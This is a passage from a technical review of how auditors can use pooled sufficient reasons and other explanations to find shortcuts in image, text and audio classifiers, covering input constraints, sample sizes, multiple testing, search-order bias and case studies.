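A marker rarely tracks a disease perfectly, and even one exception changes the result. If one healthy patient has the mark, the classifiers D and T classify that patient differently. Their reasons for diagnosing a patient with both features then differ too. For the classifier T, {T} covers more patients than {D}, so {D} is discarded. For the classifier D, {T} is no longer sufficient. We still can't distinguish D from D ∧ T, because that would take a patient with the disease and no mark. A single mislabelled record could have the same effect as a real exception, which makes strict constraints a fragile way to describe a correlation. Cooper and Bousdira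 leave correlations that fall short of a strict rule to future work.

### The case for realistic inputs

A model learns from realistic inputs, so its behaviour on unrealistic ones may be an accident of training. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) argues that such behaviour can be arbitrary and so reveals little about the model. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often distrust tests on altered inputs for this reason.

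*Rule of Thumb* also warns that a developer can exploit artificial inputs to make an unfair model look fair. This trick can fool methods that judge a model from a sample of such inputs, but its simplest version fails against formal reasons. If two real people differ only in a protected feature and get different decisions, every full-space reason for either decision contains a protected feature, however the model treats artificial inputs. A decision can still look fair when the unfairness works through a constraint, as the adoption rule shows.

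Constraints greatly affect measured results. Yu and colleagues extracted rules that held without exception in the training data, such as "husbands are married", and used them as constraints. On a census dataset, this reduced the smallest reason for a rule list's decision from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7. They also rechecked explanations from Anchors, which often fail when a solver can search the whole feature space for exceptions. With the constraints, the share that held across their datasets rose from 24% to 74% for rule lists and from 14% to 73% for boosted trees. Many of the exceptions were apparently combinations of feature values that do not occur.

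### The case for all inputs

An auditor looking for a shortcut wants to know what the model uses, and the data alone cannot show that. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine the same choice between model and data for Shapley values. An analyst can fill in missing features independently of the known ones, which creates unrealistic inputs, or in a way that respects their correlations. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions of Shapley values agree only when the features are independent.

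Chen and colleagues tested both versions on loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values. Using the rankings that ignore correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much more, because that version gives credit only to features the model uses. The version that respects correlations worked better for learning about the world. In a simulated drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the true causes, including some that the model did not use because it relied on correlated genes instead. It can also assign importance to a feature that was never an input, so Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect hidden dependence on an excluded sensitive feature.

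Constraints extracted from training data are especially risky in a search for shortcuts. If the scanner mark accompanies every case of the disease in the training set, Yu and colleagues' method could learn "disease implies mark" as a rule. The solver would then exclude the inputs that could show which feature the model uses. Yu and colleagues report that their rules were over 99% accurate on held-out data, but held-out data from the same hospital would contain the same correlation. The rule would fail only at a hospital with a different scanner, where the shortcut would do harm. Sample-based reasons are riskier still, because they treat every unrecorded combination of features as impossible.

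### What an auditor should report

Whether to exclude a combination of feature values should depend on why it is missing. An auditor can safely exclude combinations that the encoding or the meaning of the features makes impossible, such as a date in two months at once. Combinations that a law or company policy rules out are safe to exclude while that rule is in force. Combinations that are merely absent from the data should stay in, since they may appear in later inputs. Marques-Silva notes that the constraints are usually unknown. For images, nobody can write a short rule that separates photographs from static, so an auditor has to judge individual counterexamples by eye.

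Sarpong and Commey call for every attribution to come with the assumptions behind it. Pooled reasons should too, so an auditor should list the constraints and where each came from. Yu and colleagues give a procedure for finding which constraints a particular reason relies on. It works like the deletion procedure, but drops constraints instead of features. A reader who doubts one of the remaining constraints can then tell which explanations depend on it.

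Computing the reasons both with and without the doubtful constraints also helps. If the scanner mark appears only in the reasons computed without them, the auditor should publish the pair of images that proves the decision depends on the mark, and say whether a hospital could produce both. If the mark appears only in the constrained reasons, it predicts the decision, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses it. If the mark and the disease always occur together in the records, the auditor should report that the records cannot distinguish their effects, and ask for images where only one is present.

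## How many explanations are needed, and when is a pattern more than chance?

A solver can prove that a reason guarantees a decision. How often that reason will apply depends on a population, such as the patients a hospital will X-ray next year, so an auditor has to estimate the frequency from a sample. Sampling also makes some audits feasible. For the traffic signs that Bassan and colleagues tested, explaining 299 images would take 35 days on one machine, while explaining 10,000 would take more than three years.

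Some conclusions don't depend on sample size. A single reason that contains the metal token can prove that the classifier depends on it, even if the auditor chose the X-ray by hand. Sample size matters for claims about how common or rare a feature is.

### Sample sizes

Suppose the token appears in the reasons for 1% of a hospital's X-rays. The chance that it is absent from the reasons for all of n random X-rays is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An auditor who explains 300 random X-rays and never finds the token can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on its prevalence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n instances without a hit. The limit never reaches zero, and a sample of 300 can't rule out a dependence that appears in one X-ray in a million.

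To estimate a share, an auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true share and p̂ the share in the sample, then

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, this gives n = 738. The inequality holds for any true share. It also applies to a mean formal feature attribution, because each instance contributes a number between 0 and 1.

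| Goal, with 95% confidence | Random instances |
|---|---|
| Find a feature at least once if it appears for 1% of instances | 299 |
| Find it at least once if it appears for 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Estimate one feature's share to within 5 points | 738 |
| Estimate one feature's share to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Estimate the shares of 784 pixels to within 5 points, all at once | 2,071 |

A margin of five points is too wide for a rare shortcut, since it can't distinguish a share of 1% from one of 5%. The auditor may not need to explain 18,445 instances to narrow the margin. They could explain 300 loan applications, then count how many of 20,000 others match each reason. The counting takes no further solver calls unless the reasons are distance-restricted.

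These figures are numbers of instances, so a thousand reasons for ten X-rays are still a sample of ten. Several X-rays of one patient may be little better than one. The figures also hold only if the software finds the feature whenever it appears in some reason. Suppose the token is in a reason for 1% of X-rays, but the software computes one reason per image and returns that reason only a tenth of the time. The chance of finding the token is then 0.1% per image, so the auditor needs 2,995 images instead of 299.

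The upper limit holds only if the sample is random and the population stays the same after deployment. A folder of interesting cases meets neither condition. Even a random sample from one hospital gives no upper limit for another hospital, where technicians may put the token somewhere else. A sample of 300 X-rays from ten hospitals includes only about 30 from each. If none of those 30 is a hit, the upper limit for that hospital is almost 10%.

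### Searching many candidates

A minimal reason over the full feature space never includes a feature that the classifier ignores, even by chance. But differences in how often a feature appears in the reasons can be due to chance. For example, in one sample the token might appear more often in the reasons for wrong diagnoses than in those for correct ones, even though there is no such difference in the population.

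The risk of a chance finding grows with the number of patterns an auditor examines. Canizales and colleagues use vocabularies of up to 300 concepts, and one of their algorithms tries every explanation of one or two concepts. A vocabulary of 300 concepts contains 44,850 pairs. Suppose an auditor tests, at the 5% significance level, whether each pair is more common in the explanations for misclassified images than in those for other images. Even if no pair differed in the population, about 2,240 would appear significant by chance.

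The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a pair passes only if its p-value is below about one in 900,000. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. A less strict approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 10% / 44,850, and flags the k pairs with the smallest p-values. If it flags 200, the auditor should expect roughly 20 false alarms, which is tolerable if someone will check each pair anyway. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way, which may not hold when many pairs share a concept.

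Choosing a pattern for its frequency and then measuring it on the same data exaggerates that frequency. If each of 784 pixels appears in the reasons for 10% of images, independently of the others, the most frequent pixel in a sample of 300 images will typically appear in about 16%. The excess is due to chance, and in a fresh sample the same pixel would appear in about 10%.

This can be corrected without new data. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether the top-ranked feature truly ranks first, using a probability calculation conditioned on its having ranked first in the sample. They applied the test to Shapley values for a neural network trained on German credit data. At the 5% level, they could not confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants they examined.

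The uncertainty in that experiment came from random sampling inside SHAP, and a complete list of formal reasons involves no such sampling. But Goldwasser and Hooker's method also covers scores averaged over a random sample of instances, such as mean formal feature attribution. It assumes that the averages are roughly normal and independent of each other. Normality is doubtful for a feature that appears in only three out of 300 explanations, so the method is better for ranking common features than for finding rare shortcuts.

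Ranking features takes much more data when their importance is similar. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) proves a bound for a method that averages each feature's rank over many small random subsets of features. The number of subsets required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so separating two features whose average ranks are half as far apart takes about four times as many subsets.

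Explanations take a lot of computation, so an auditor may want to compute them one at a time and stop as soon as a result looks significant. This makes ordinary p-values invalid, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a sequential test with a stricter threshold, which remains valid whenever the auditor stops. The other is to discard the data used in each failed comparison and draw new data before testing again.

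### Patterns that come from the search

A larger sample reduces random error, but it makes a bias in the explanation software look more convincing. Consider a classifier that treats all pixels alike and calls a 28-by-28 image "bright" if at least 100 of them are white. For an all-white image, any 100 pixels form a sufficient reason. If the deletion procedure works from the top left to the bottom right, it frees the first 684 pixels and keeps the last 100, which fill the bottom three and a half rows. Across thousands of nearly white images, a heatmap of the pooled reasons would misleadingly suggest that the classifier relies mainly on the bottom border. With a random order for each all-white image, every pixel would appear in about 13% of the reasons.

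*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in real networks. The study looked for small sets of pixels that keep a network confident when the rest of the image is masked. Its search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 test image remain. For one network, ResNet20, these pixels were concentrated along the bottom border.

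Carter and colleagues suspected the cause was how the search handled ties. When masking any of several pixels has the same effect on the confidence, the program must choose one, and theirs always used the same rule. They added a tiny amount of noise to the network's outputs to break ties at random, and repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. The pixels were now concentrated near the center.

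Another search algorithm, which uses gradients to choose the pixels to mask, gave heatmaps concentrated at the edges for the same dataset. Carter and colleagues point out that every sufficient input subset passed a check on the model, so the heatmaps correctly show pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. This justifies trusting the individual subsets, but not inferring that a network relies more on the border than the center, because a different search can find equally valid subsets elsewhere.

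Auditors can test whether a concentration comes from the search order by rerunning the search in several random orders and checking whether the concentration disappears. One that remains could still come from another property of the algorithm, so it is also worth trying a second algorithm on a few hundred instances.

### Missing and unfinished explanations

Time limits remove some instances from the sample, probably not at random. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the slowest decisions took up to eight hours to explain, so a one-hour limit would have excluded them. They also note that a solver usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. An image with a very short reason needs many of these proofs, because the search can free almost every pixel. A time limit might therefore exclude the images in which a small mark decides the outcome.

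An auditor can calculate how much the unfinished cases could change the result. Suppose the software finishes explaining 900 of 1,000 X-rays and finds the token in the reasons for 18 of them, which is 2%. The true share in the sample is 1.8% if none of the other 100 has such a reason, and 11.8% if all of them do. Explaining more X-rays under the same time limit won't narrow this range, but rerunning a random selection of the unfinished cases with a longer limit will.

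Time limits on single queries cause a different error. They can leave unneeded pixels in an explanation, as in the tests by De Palma and colleagues. If queries about one part of the image tend to be harder, more unneeded pixels will remain there, and the pooled explanations will make the model appear to rely on that part more than it does.

A time limit can affect what an audit finds. Canizales and colleagues allowed ten hours per run. With one method of erasing concepts, their hitting-set algorithm found contrastive explanations but timed out before it found any sufficient reasons. Every image in the study has sufficient reasons, because the researchers kept only images whose label stayed the same when all concepts were present. The algorithm therefore found none because of the order of its search and how long it took. Selecting images this way also limits the conclusions to cases that the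 concept vocabulary can represent.

Stopping an enumeration early can bias the attributions for instances that do stay in the sample. The search chooses each reason to differ from earlier ones or to complete a hitting set, so the first ones it finds are not a random sample of them all. In the paper that introduced formal feature attribution, Yu and colleagues measured the error on images of 10 by 10 pixels:

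| Time allowed per image | Average error per pixel | Rank correlation with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| 2 minutes | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.80 to 0.92 |

The ranges cover three datasets with 15 images each. These errors are modest, but an average over 100 pixels can hide a large error for a single pixel. Yu and colleagues could not compute exact scores for full-size images, so they compared each result with what the same search produced after two hours. Agreement shows that the scores have stabilized, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with exact scores. If the search finds the same kind of reason first on every image, averaging over more images will not remove the resulting error.

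### Held-out halves, retrained models and reference models

An auditor can avoid testing a pattern on the data that suggested it by splitting the instances at random into two halves. The auditor explores one half and writes down, say, the 20 most suspicious pairs of concepts. Only those 20 need testing on the other half, so the Bonferroni threshold is one in 400 instead of one in 900,000.

Canizales and colleagues use halves differently. They list up to five of the most frequent explanations in each half, then divide the number of entries that appear in both lists by the total number of distinct entries across the two. Two lists of five with four entries in common score 4/6, or 0.67. They argue that a high score is very unlikely to arise by chance, because there are thousands of possible explanations. If all 44,850 pairs were equally likely to reach the top five, two lists would share an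 entry only about once in 1,800 attempts.

Agreement between the halves rules out an accident of sampling but not a fault that affects both, because both go through the same model, vocabulary and erasure method. For example, if erasing "fog" damages the internal representation of most images, "fog" will top both lists for a reason unrelated to fog. The samples of the model's mistakes were also small, typically fewer than 100 images. With 50 images in a half, a reason that never appears there could still apply to almost 6% of such mistakes.

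Retraining the model with different random starting values shows whether a pattern comes from the data and training method or is peculiar to one network. Retrained copies can differ a lot. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's chosen pixels to a retrained copy, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. A pattern that disappears on retraining is still present in the original model, so if the hospital uses that model, the auditor should report the pattern but not attribute it to the dataset.

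Running the whole procedure on a reference model gives the most direct estimate of how often it raises a false alarm. The auditor trains this model the same way as the suspect model, but on data without the suspected correlation. For the X-rays, the auditor could edit the training images so that the token's presence and position are unrelated to the hospital and the diagnosis. Removing every token would be a poorer comparison, because a model that had never seen one might react to it unpredictably.

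The auditor then explains the same test images for both models. The token may well appear in some of the reference model's reasons, since a large network can depend slightly on nearly every pixel, so the auditor compares how often it appears for each model. Suppose it is in the reasons for 12% of the suspect model's diagnoses, and between 1% and 4% for each of 19 reference models. If the suspect model were no different from the others, it would have the highest figure of the 20 one time in 20, so this result is significant at the 5% level. This takes twenty times as many explanations, plus training the reference models, and an auditor without the training data can't do it.

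### Auditors who cannot inspect the model

All of this assumes the auditor can trust the explanations, but a lender that wants to look fair might invent them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what outsiders can check if they see only a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each.

An explanation can be described as a region around the instance and a simple rule that is supposed to match the classifier there. A sufficient reason fits this description because its region contains every input with the same fixed values, and its rule gives them all the same class. To check a reason such as {good grades, rich hometown}, the auditor looks for other applicants with both and sees whether the college admitted them too. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the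 auditor wants to know how many explanations fail.

The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, λ, as the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. They prove that, for any auditing method, there are a classifier and a set of explanations that defeat it at least a third of the time unless the sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds by splitting the data in two and checking the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

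$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases. Here γ is the error rate at which an explanation fails, ε₁ is the relative margin allowed around that rate, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share. If the smallest region holds 1% of the population, γ is 10% and ε₁ is 10%, the second term alone is a million.

Regions are often far smaller than 1%. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. Similarly, a sufficient reason that fixes 50 pixels of a photograph probably matches no other photograph,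 so nobody could refute it from recorded decisions, even if the company had made it up.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders need more access to the model. With that access, an auditor can check a formal reason with a solver and needs no matching cases. Auditors' prospects are also better when the explanations are honest. *XAudit* (2022) studies how much explanations reduce the number of questions an auditor must ask a model. The worst-case results were discouraging, but in experiments every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of questions.

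True explanations can still mislead. The college could give Lisa the reason {good grades, exam} and never mention {good grades, rich hometown}, which is equally valid. It could do the same for every admitted applicant who passed the exam, and no accuracy check would find a problem. An auditor should therefore control the search order or request all the reasons, at least for a random sample of cases.

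### Changing the feature itself

A pattern can pass all these checks and we can still misinterpret it. Suppose the reasons for pneumonia diagnoses often include pixels in the upper left corner of the X-ray, in both halves of the data and for every search order. That corner usually contains both the token and the patient's shoulder, and sick patients may lie at a different angle. The frequency of those pixels can't show whether the model uses the token or the shoulder.

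The auditor can test how many diagnoses depend on the token by removing it and running the model again, which needs no solver. Edits leave traces that could also affect the model, so the auditor should make a similar edit elsewhere in each image as a control. If removing the token changes 45 of 300 diagnoses and the control edit changes six, the token affects far more diagnoses than the editing does. If both change about 45, the model may just be reacting to the editing.

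Adding the token to healthy patients' X-rays is also a useful test. Removing it may change nothing when other features are also enough for the decision, as with the photographer's signature.

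## Have pooled reasons found shortcuts in image, sound and text classifiers?

Researchers have used pooled explanations to find several shortcuts that they had deliberately built into a classifier's training data. In ordinary classifiers, pooling has mostly produced suspected shortcuts that still need testing. Because a solver can take hours to prove one sufficient reason for a small photograph, this evidence comes from weaker methods, which run the model on a limited number of altered inputs and record the results.

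### Subsets that are enough when the rest is masked

A sufficient input subset is a small set of input values that keeps a model's confidence above a threshold when neutral values replace all the others. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) find these subsets with the backward selection described earlier, which at each step masks the feature whose removal leaves the confidence highest. They mask every feature this way, then restore them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold again.

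Imagine a network that is 95% confident that a photograph shows a boat, and a threshold of 70%:

| Step | Regions still visible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | water, hull, sail, sky | 95% |
| Mask the sky | water, hull, sail | 92% |
| Mask the sail | water, hull | 80% |
| Mask the hull | water | 50% |
| Mask the water | none | 10% |

Restoring the water raises the confidence to 50%, and also restoring the hull raises it to 80%, so the subset is {water, hull}. The program then masks both and searches the other regions for a second subset. If the sail and sky together can't reach 70%, the search ends.

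Carter and colleagues mask a feature by replacing it with its average value across the data, so their guarantee is much weaker than that of a sufficient reason, which has to hold for every value of the other features. Suppose a model labels a photograph "boat" if it contains water and no wheels. With everything else masked, the water is enough for that label, because the grey that replaces the rest of the photograph contains no wheels. But the water isn't a sufficient reason, because adding wheels would change the label. So a subset that is enough in one photograph may not be enough in another.

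Some of the theory still holds. In a subset found by backward selection, masking any single feature drops the confidence below the threshold. The inputs before and after that step differ only in that feature, so the model's output must depend on it, at least when most of the input is masked. But masking replaces a feature with its average value, so masking a feature that already has that value changes nothing, and the feature never appears in a subset. The method could therefore miss a shortcut such as a mid-grey mark in the corner of a picture.

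Carter and colleagues cluster the subsets from many inputs to describe a model as a whole. For handwritten 4s, they found eight groups, including one made of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that other digits lack. They also compared two networks that predict how highly a beer review rates the aroma. Two of the groups, "delicious" and "very nice", came entirely from one network. These phrases praise the beer in general, so that network probably relies partly on the reviewer's overall enthusiasm. A group built around "complex aroma" came mostly from the other network. Nobody had planted this difference, and there was little sign of it in the two networks' performance. Reviews that praise the taste but criticise the smell would be a good test of whether the difference matters.

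### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Carter and colleagues later applied the method to photographs in a study of overinterpretation, which occurs when a network confidently classifies an image from pixels that mean nothing to a person. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10 images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, less than 5% of an image's pixels were enough to keep the confidence that high.

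Four people tried to classify 100 of these images from the 5% of pixels that backward selection masked last. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole image. The networks did almost as well on these pixels as on whole images:

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
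| Whole images | Chosen 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Networks trained on whole images were poor at classifying each other's pixel subsets. ResNet20 and VGG16 classified less than 30% of ResNet18's subsets correctly, little better than the retrained copy described earlier. New networks trained on another architecture's subsets reached 92% to 95% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are real statistical patterns in the dataset, which a network can learn even though people can't see them.

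Their figures suggest another explanation for at least part of this result. A ResNet20 trained on whole images scores 92.5%, but one trained on pixels selected using ResNet18 scores 94.9%, almost exactly what ResNet18 scores on those pixels. VGG16 also reaches 94.9% with the ResNet18 pixels, but only 92.5% with pixels selected using ResNet20. The new network's accuracy therefore follows that of the network used to select the pixels. The search keeps pixels that support the original network's prediction, in test images as well as training images, so the selection can itself reveal the prediction. A new network may be learning to infer the prediction from which pixels were kept, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of what it would have learned from the photographs alone.

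Backward selection on ImageNet would have needed about four billion runs of the network per image, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. The Inception v3 network needed only 9% of the pixels on average to stay at least 90% confident. Some of these subsets of pixels look like shortcuts. For a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

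Across 1,000 images the pixels gathered at the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The search method may have contributed to this pattern, since the gradient method favoured the borders on CIFAR-10 too. Carter and colleagues computed only one subset per image. The pizza itself might have formed another, and the network may use both when given the whole image. Masking the plate and table while leaving the pizza visible would show whether the network needs them.

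An auditor could inspect images with unusually small subsets first, because misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones. This was true even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally mean that more pixels were needed. These findings are about image classifiers of the late 2010s, and newer models may behave differently.

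### Why pixels do not pool

The handwritten digits were easy to cluster because they are centred and similar in size, so the same stroke falls on roughly the same pixels in each image. In ordinary photographs, an object can be anywhere. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) gives the example of a watermark that may appear in any corner. Averaging the heatmaps spreads the watermark over all four corners, which makes it easy to miss.

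Clustering heatmaps doesn't necessarily help find shortcuts. Hinns and Martens placed handwritten digits at four positions in a larger image and applied spectral relevance analysis, which grouped the heatmaps mainly by the digits' position instead of their shape. Heatmaps can also miss the property behind a shortcut because they only show where the relevant pixels are. If each digit has its own background colour, for example, a heatmap can highlight the background without showing that its colour decides the label.

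Pooling explanations across photographs requires names that apply to more than one image, such as "watermark" or "water". A program can get those names from the classifier's internal representation or from a second model that labels parts of the image.

### Reasons made of concepts

Canizales and colleagues compute reasons from concepts in a model's internal representation. They split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which chooses a class from that list. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of embeddings.

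The directions come from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To get a direction for "harbour", the program puts the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour", and averages CLIP's embeddings of them, so it needs no labelled pictures of harbours. For other classifiers, Canizales and colleagues learn a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's and another map back.

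A concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the image's embedding. The strength can be negative, which roughly means that the image resembles the concept less than an average image does. Erasing a concept means editing the embedding so that this strength becomes zero. Simply subtracting the "water" part of an embedding would also weaken related concepts such as "harbour", because their directions overlap. The study's own erasure method instead makes the smallest edit that removes one concept and preserves the scores of the rest:

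$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}(C^\top z - t)$$

In the formula, z is the original embedding and r is the edited one. The columns of C are the concept directions, t lists the desired scores, and the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which works even when some directions are redundant. For a two-dimensional example, let "water" be (1, 0), "harbour" (0.6, 0.8) and the image (2, 1), so that both concepts score 2. Simply subtracting the water component gives (0, 1), which lowers the harbour score to 0.8, while the formula gives (0, 2.5), which keeps it at 2. The study also tests two older erasure methods, SPLiCE and LEACE.

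A concept-based sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts the program erases. Its guarantee is narrower than that of an ordinary sufficient reason because it covers only embeddings made by erasing concepts from the image being explained, not other images or stronger versions of a concept.

150 concepts have far too many combinations to check, so Canizales and colleagues assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it still gives the original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring one of them won't change the prediction. They can then check a set in a single run by erasing everything outside it.

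They tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to the most widely applicable reasons. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of tests for a VGG19 network that mistook lakes for pasture, but in only 53% for a ResNet18 that mistook rivers for annual crops. Many of the ResNet18's supposed reasons hold when all other concepts are absent but fail when some are added back, so they aren't sufficient reasons by the study's own definition.

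The contrastive explanations are better supported, because erasing a set of concepts and seeing the prediction change is direct evidence. Canizales and colleagues prove that the single-run check gives the correct minimal sets even if the head is not monotonic. But the proof requires checking every smaller subset, and their deletion step tries removing only one concept at a time.

Testing each image's reasons on all the other images, as described earlier, finds many more reasons per image. For the photographs of cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, the average rose from 43 to 548.

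### What the concept histograms contained

The study covers three architectures: CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19. It uses two datasets, RIVAL10, which has photographs of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of land. For each model, Canizales and colleagues explained groups of images that it classified correctly and groups that it confused with another class. These are some of the most widely applicable sufficient reasons:

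| Model | Correct label | Concept | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Frog | reptile | 94% |
| ResNet18 | Car | flight (negative) | 88% |
| ResNet18 | Car | taxi | 86% |
| ResNet18 | Annual crop | plate | 99% |
| VGG19 | Annual crop | modest | 96% |
| VGG19 | Cat | milk | 57% |

In most of the groups, ten or fewer reasons covered every image, although the full lists contained hundreds or thousands. Reasons with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. The most frequent reasons were mostly the same in random halves of a group, but for some combinations of search and erasure method the two halves had none of these reasons in common. When the researchers mixed several groups, each reason's coverage fell sharply, so the reasons seem specific to the behaviour they explain.

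Some pooled reasons are hard to believe, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the five most widely applicable reasons for CLIP classifying images as annual crops. One reason for its ship classifications combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". To estimate how often a model relied on irrelevant concepts, Canizales and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Most reasons were at least partly plausible by this measure, and many mixed relevant concepts with irrelevant ones.

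The judgement depends on the word's meaning, which may not match the direction in the embedding space that the reason depends on. The vocabulary came from common words in captions of everyday photographs, and the researchers removed words too similar to the class names. A satellite image of farmland can therefore be described only with words that weren't chosen for satellite images. "Plate" may be the nearest remaining word for a flat brown surface, in which case the model is using the field itself. "Taxi" could likewise stand for "car".

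Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's reasons may have been the least plausible because the linear maps were inaccurate. VGG19's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, compared with 512 for CLIP's, and VGG19 did worst in checks of whether concepts survived translation in both directions. Inaccurate maps explain "fairy" less convincingly, because that reason came from CLIP, which did much better in the same checks.

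The researchers also tested whether the concepts corresponded to visible things. They used an image generator to remove the concepts in a contrastive explanation from each picture, such as the sea and freight around a ship. Erasing those concepts from the embedding had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited images kept their original class. The embeddings of the edited images still contained the concepts.

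Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers missing concepts from context. If so, the "sea" direction is partly a response to the ship, and an auditor can't take {sea} as proof that the model needs water in the image. None of the models had a known shortcut planted in it, so the study can't show how often the method would find one. Its histograms are useful for listing possible shortcuts, but edits to real images are needed to narrow the list.

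### Counting the edits that change a label

Hinns and Martens use a segmentation model to divide each image into named regions, such as "rock" or "person". A program blurs, recolours or repaints one region at a time and records the region's name if the classifier's label changes. A counterfactual frequency table then lists how often each name was recorded. Editing each recorded region changed the label, so the region contains a contrastive explanation.

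One test of pooled reasons used action photographs in which all the training pictures of climbing show natural rock walls and the test pictures show indoor ones. The classifier was right on 99.4% of the training pictures and 21.4% of the test pictures. In the training pictures of climbing, rock accounted for 46.2% of the edits that changed the label, followed by trees with 11.7%. An auditor without any indoor pictures could have suspected from these percentages that the classifier was using rock as a shortcut for recognizing climbing.

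The same table is much less informative about diving, where the training pictures are mostly underwater. Blurring water, the most frequent region, changed the label only twice. The classifier may not have relied on the water, but blurring was also a poor test, because blurred water still looks like water.

The choice of denominator matters as well. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, then trained a classifier on the set. Two ways of counting the results gave very different rankings:

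| Region edited | Label changed, share of all images | Label changed, share of images where the region was found |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The watermark was last among the seven regions listed in the first ranking and first in the second. Trees change more labels overall because they are in far more pictures. Even in the second ranking, the watermark barely beat "banner", at 23.8%, so an auditor without inside knowledge might not have singled it out. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the program repainted the watermarks but blurred most other regions. The segmentation model looked for watermarks only because the researchers told it to, so this test shows that researchers can use a table to confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a shortcut they didn't already suspect.

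Hinns and Martens replaced the water with grass in pictures of rowing boats. This changed the label given by a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, about 70% of the time, whereas very few labels changed when Canizales and colleagues removed the sea around ships. One likely cause of the difference is that ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes and the other classifiers chose among only ten, so a small disturbance can more easily change ResNet-50's label to a similar class, such as "tub". The image generator also sometimes damaged other parts of the picture, including the faces of people in the boats, so this damage probably caused some of the label changes.

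### Recurring sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use language models to name what their explanations have in common. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silence different combinations of pieces, and estimate how much each piece affects the classifier's output.
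2. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a text model summarise the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five recurring concepts. Keep a concept if at least three of the six agree on it.

To test the method, they trained classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They checked which classifiers had learned the shortcut by comparing each classifier's scores on test clips with and without the extra sound. The score is the average of accuracy on the target class and accuracy on all other clips.

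| Target and extra sound | Score with extra sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | speaking, water splashing |
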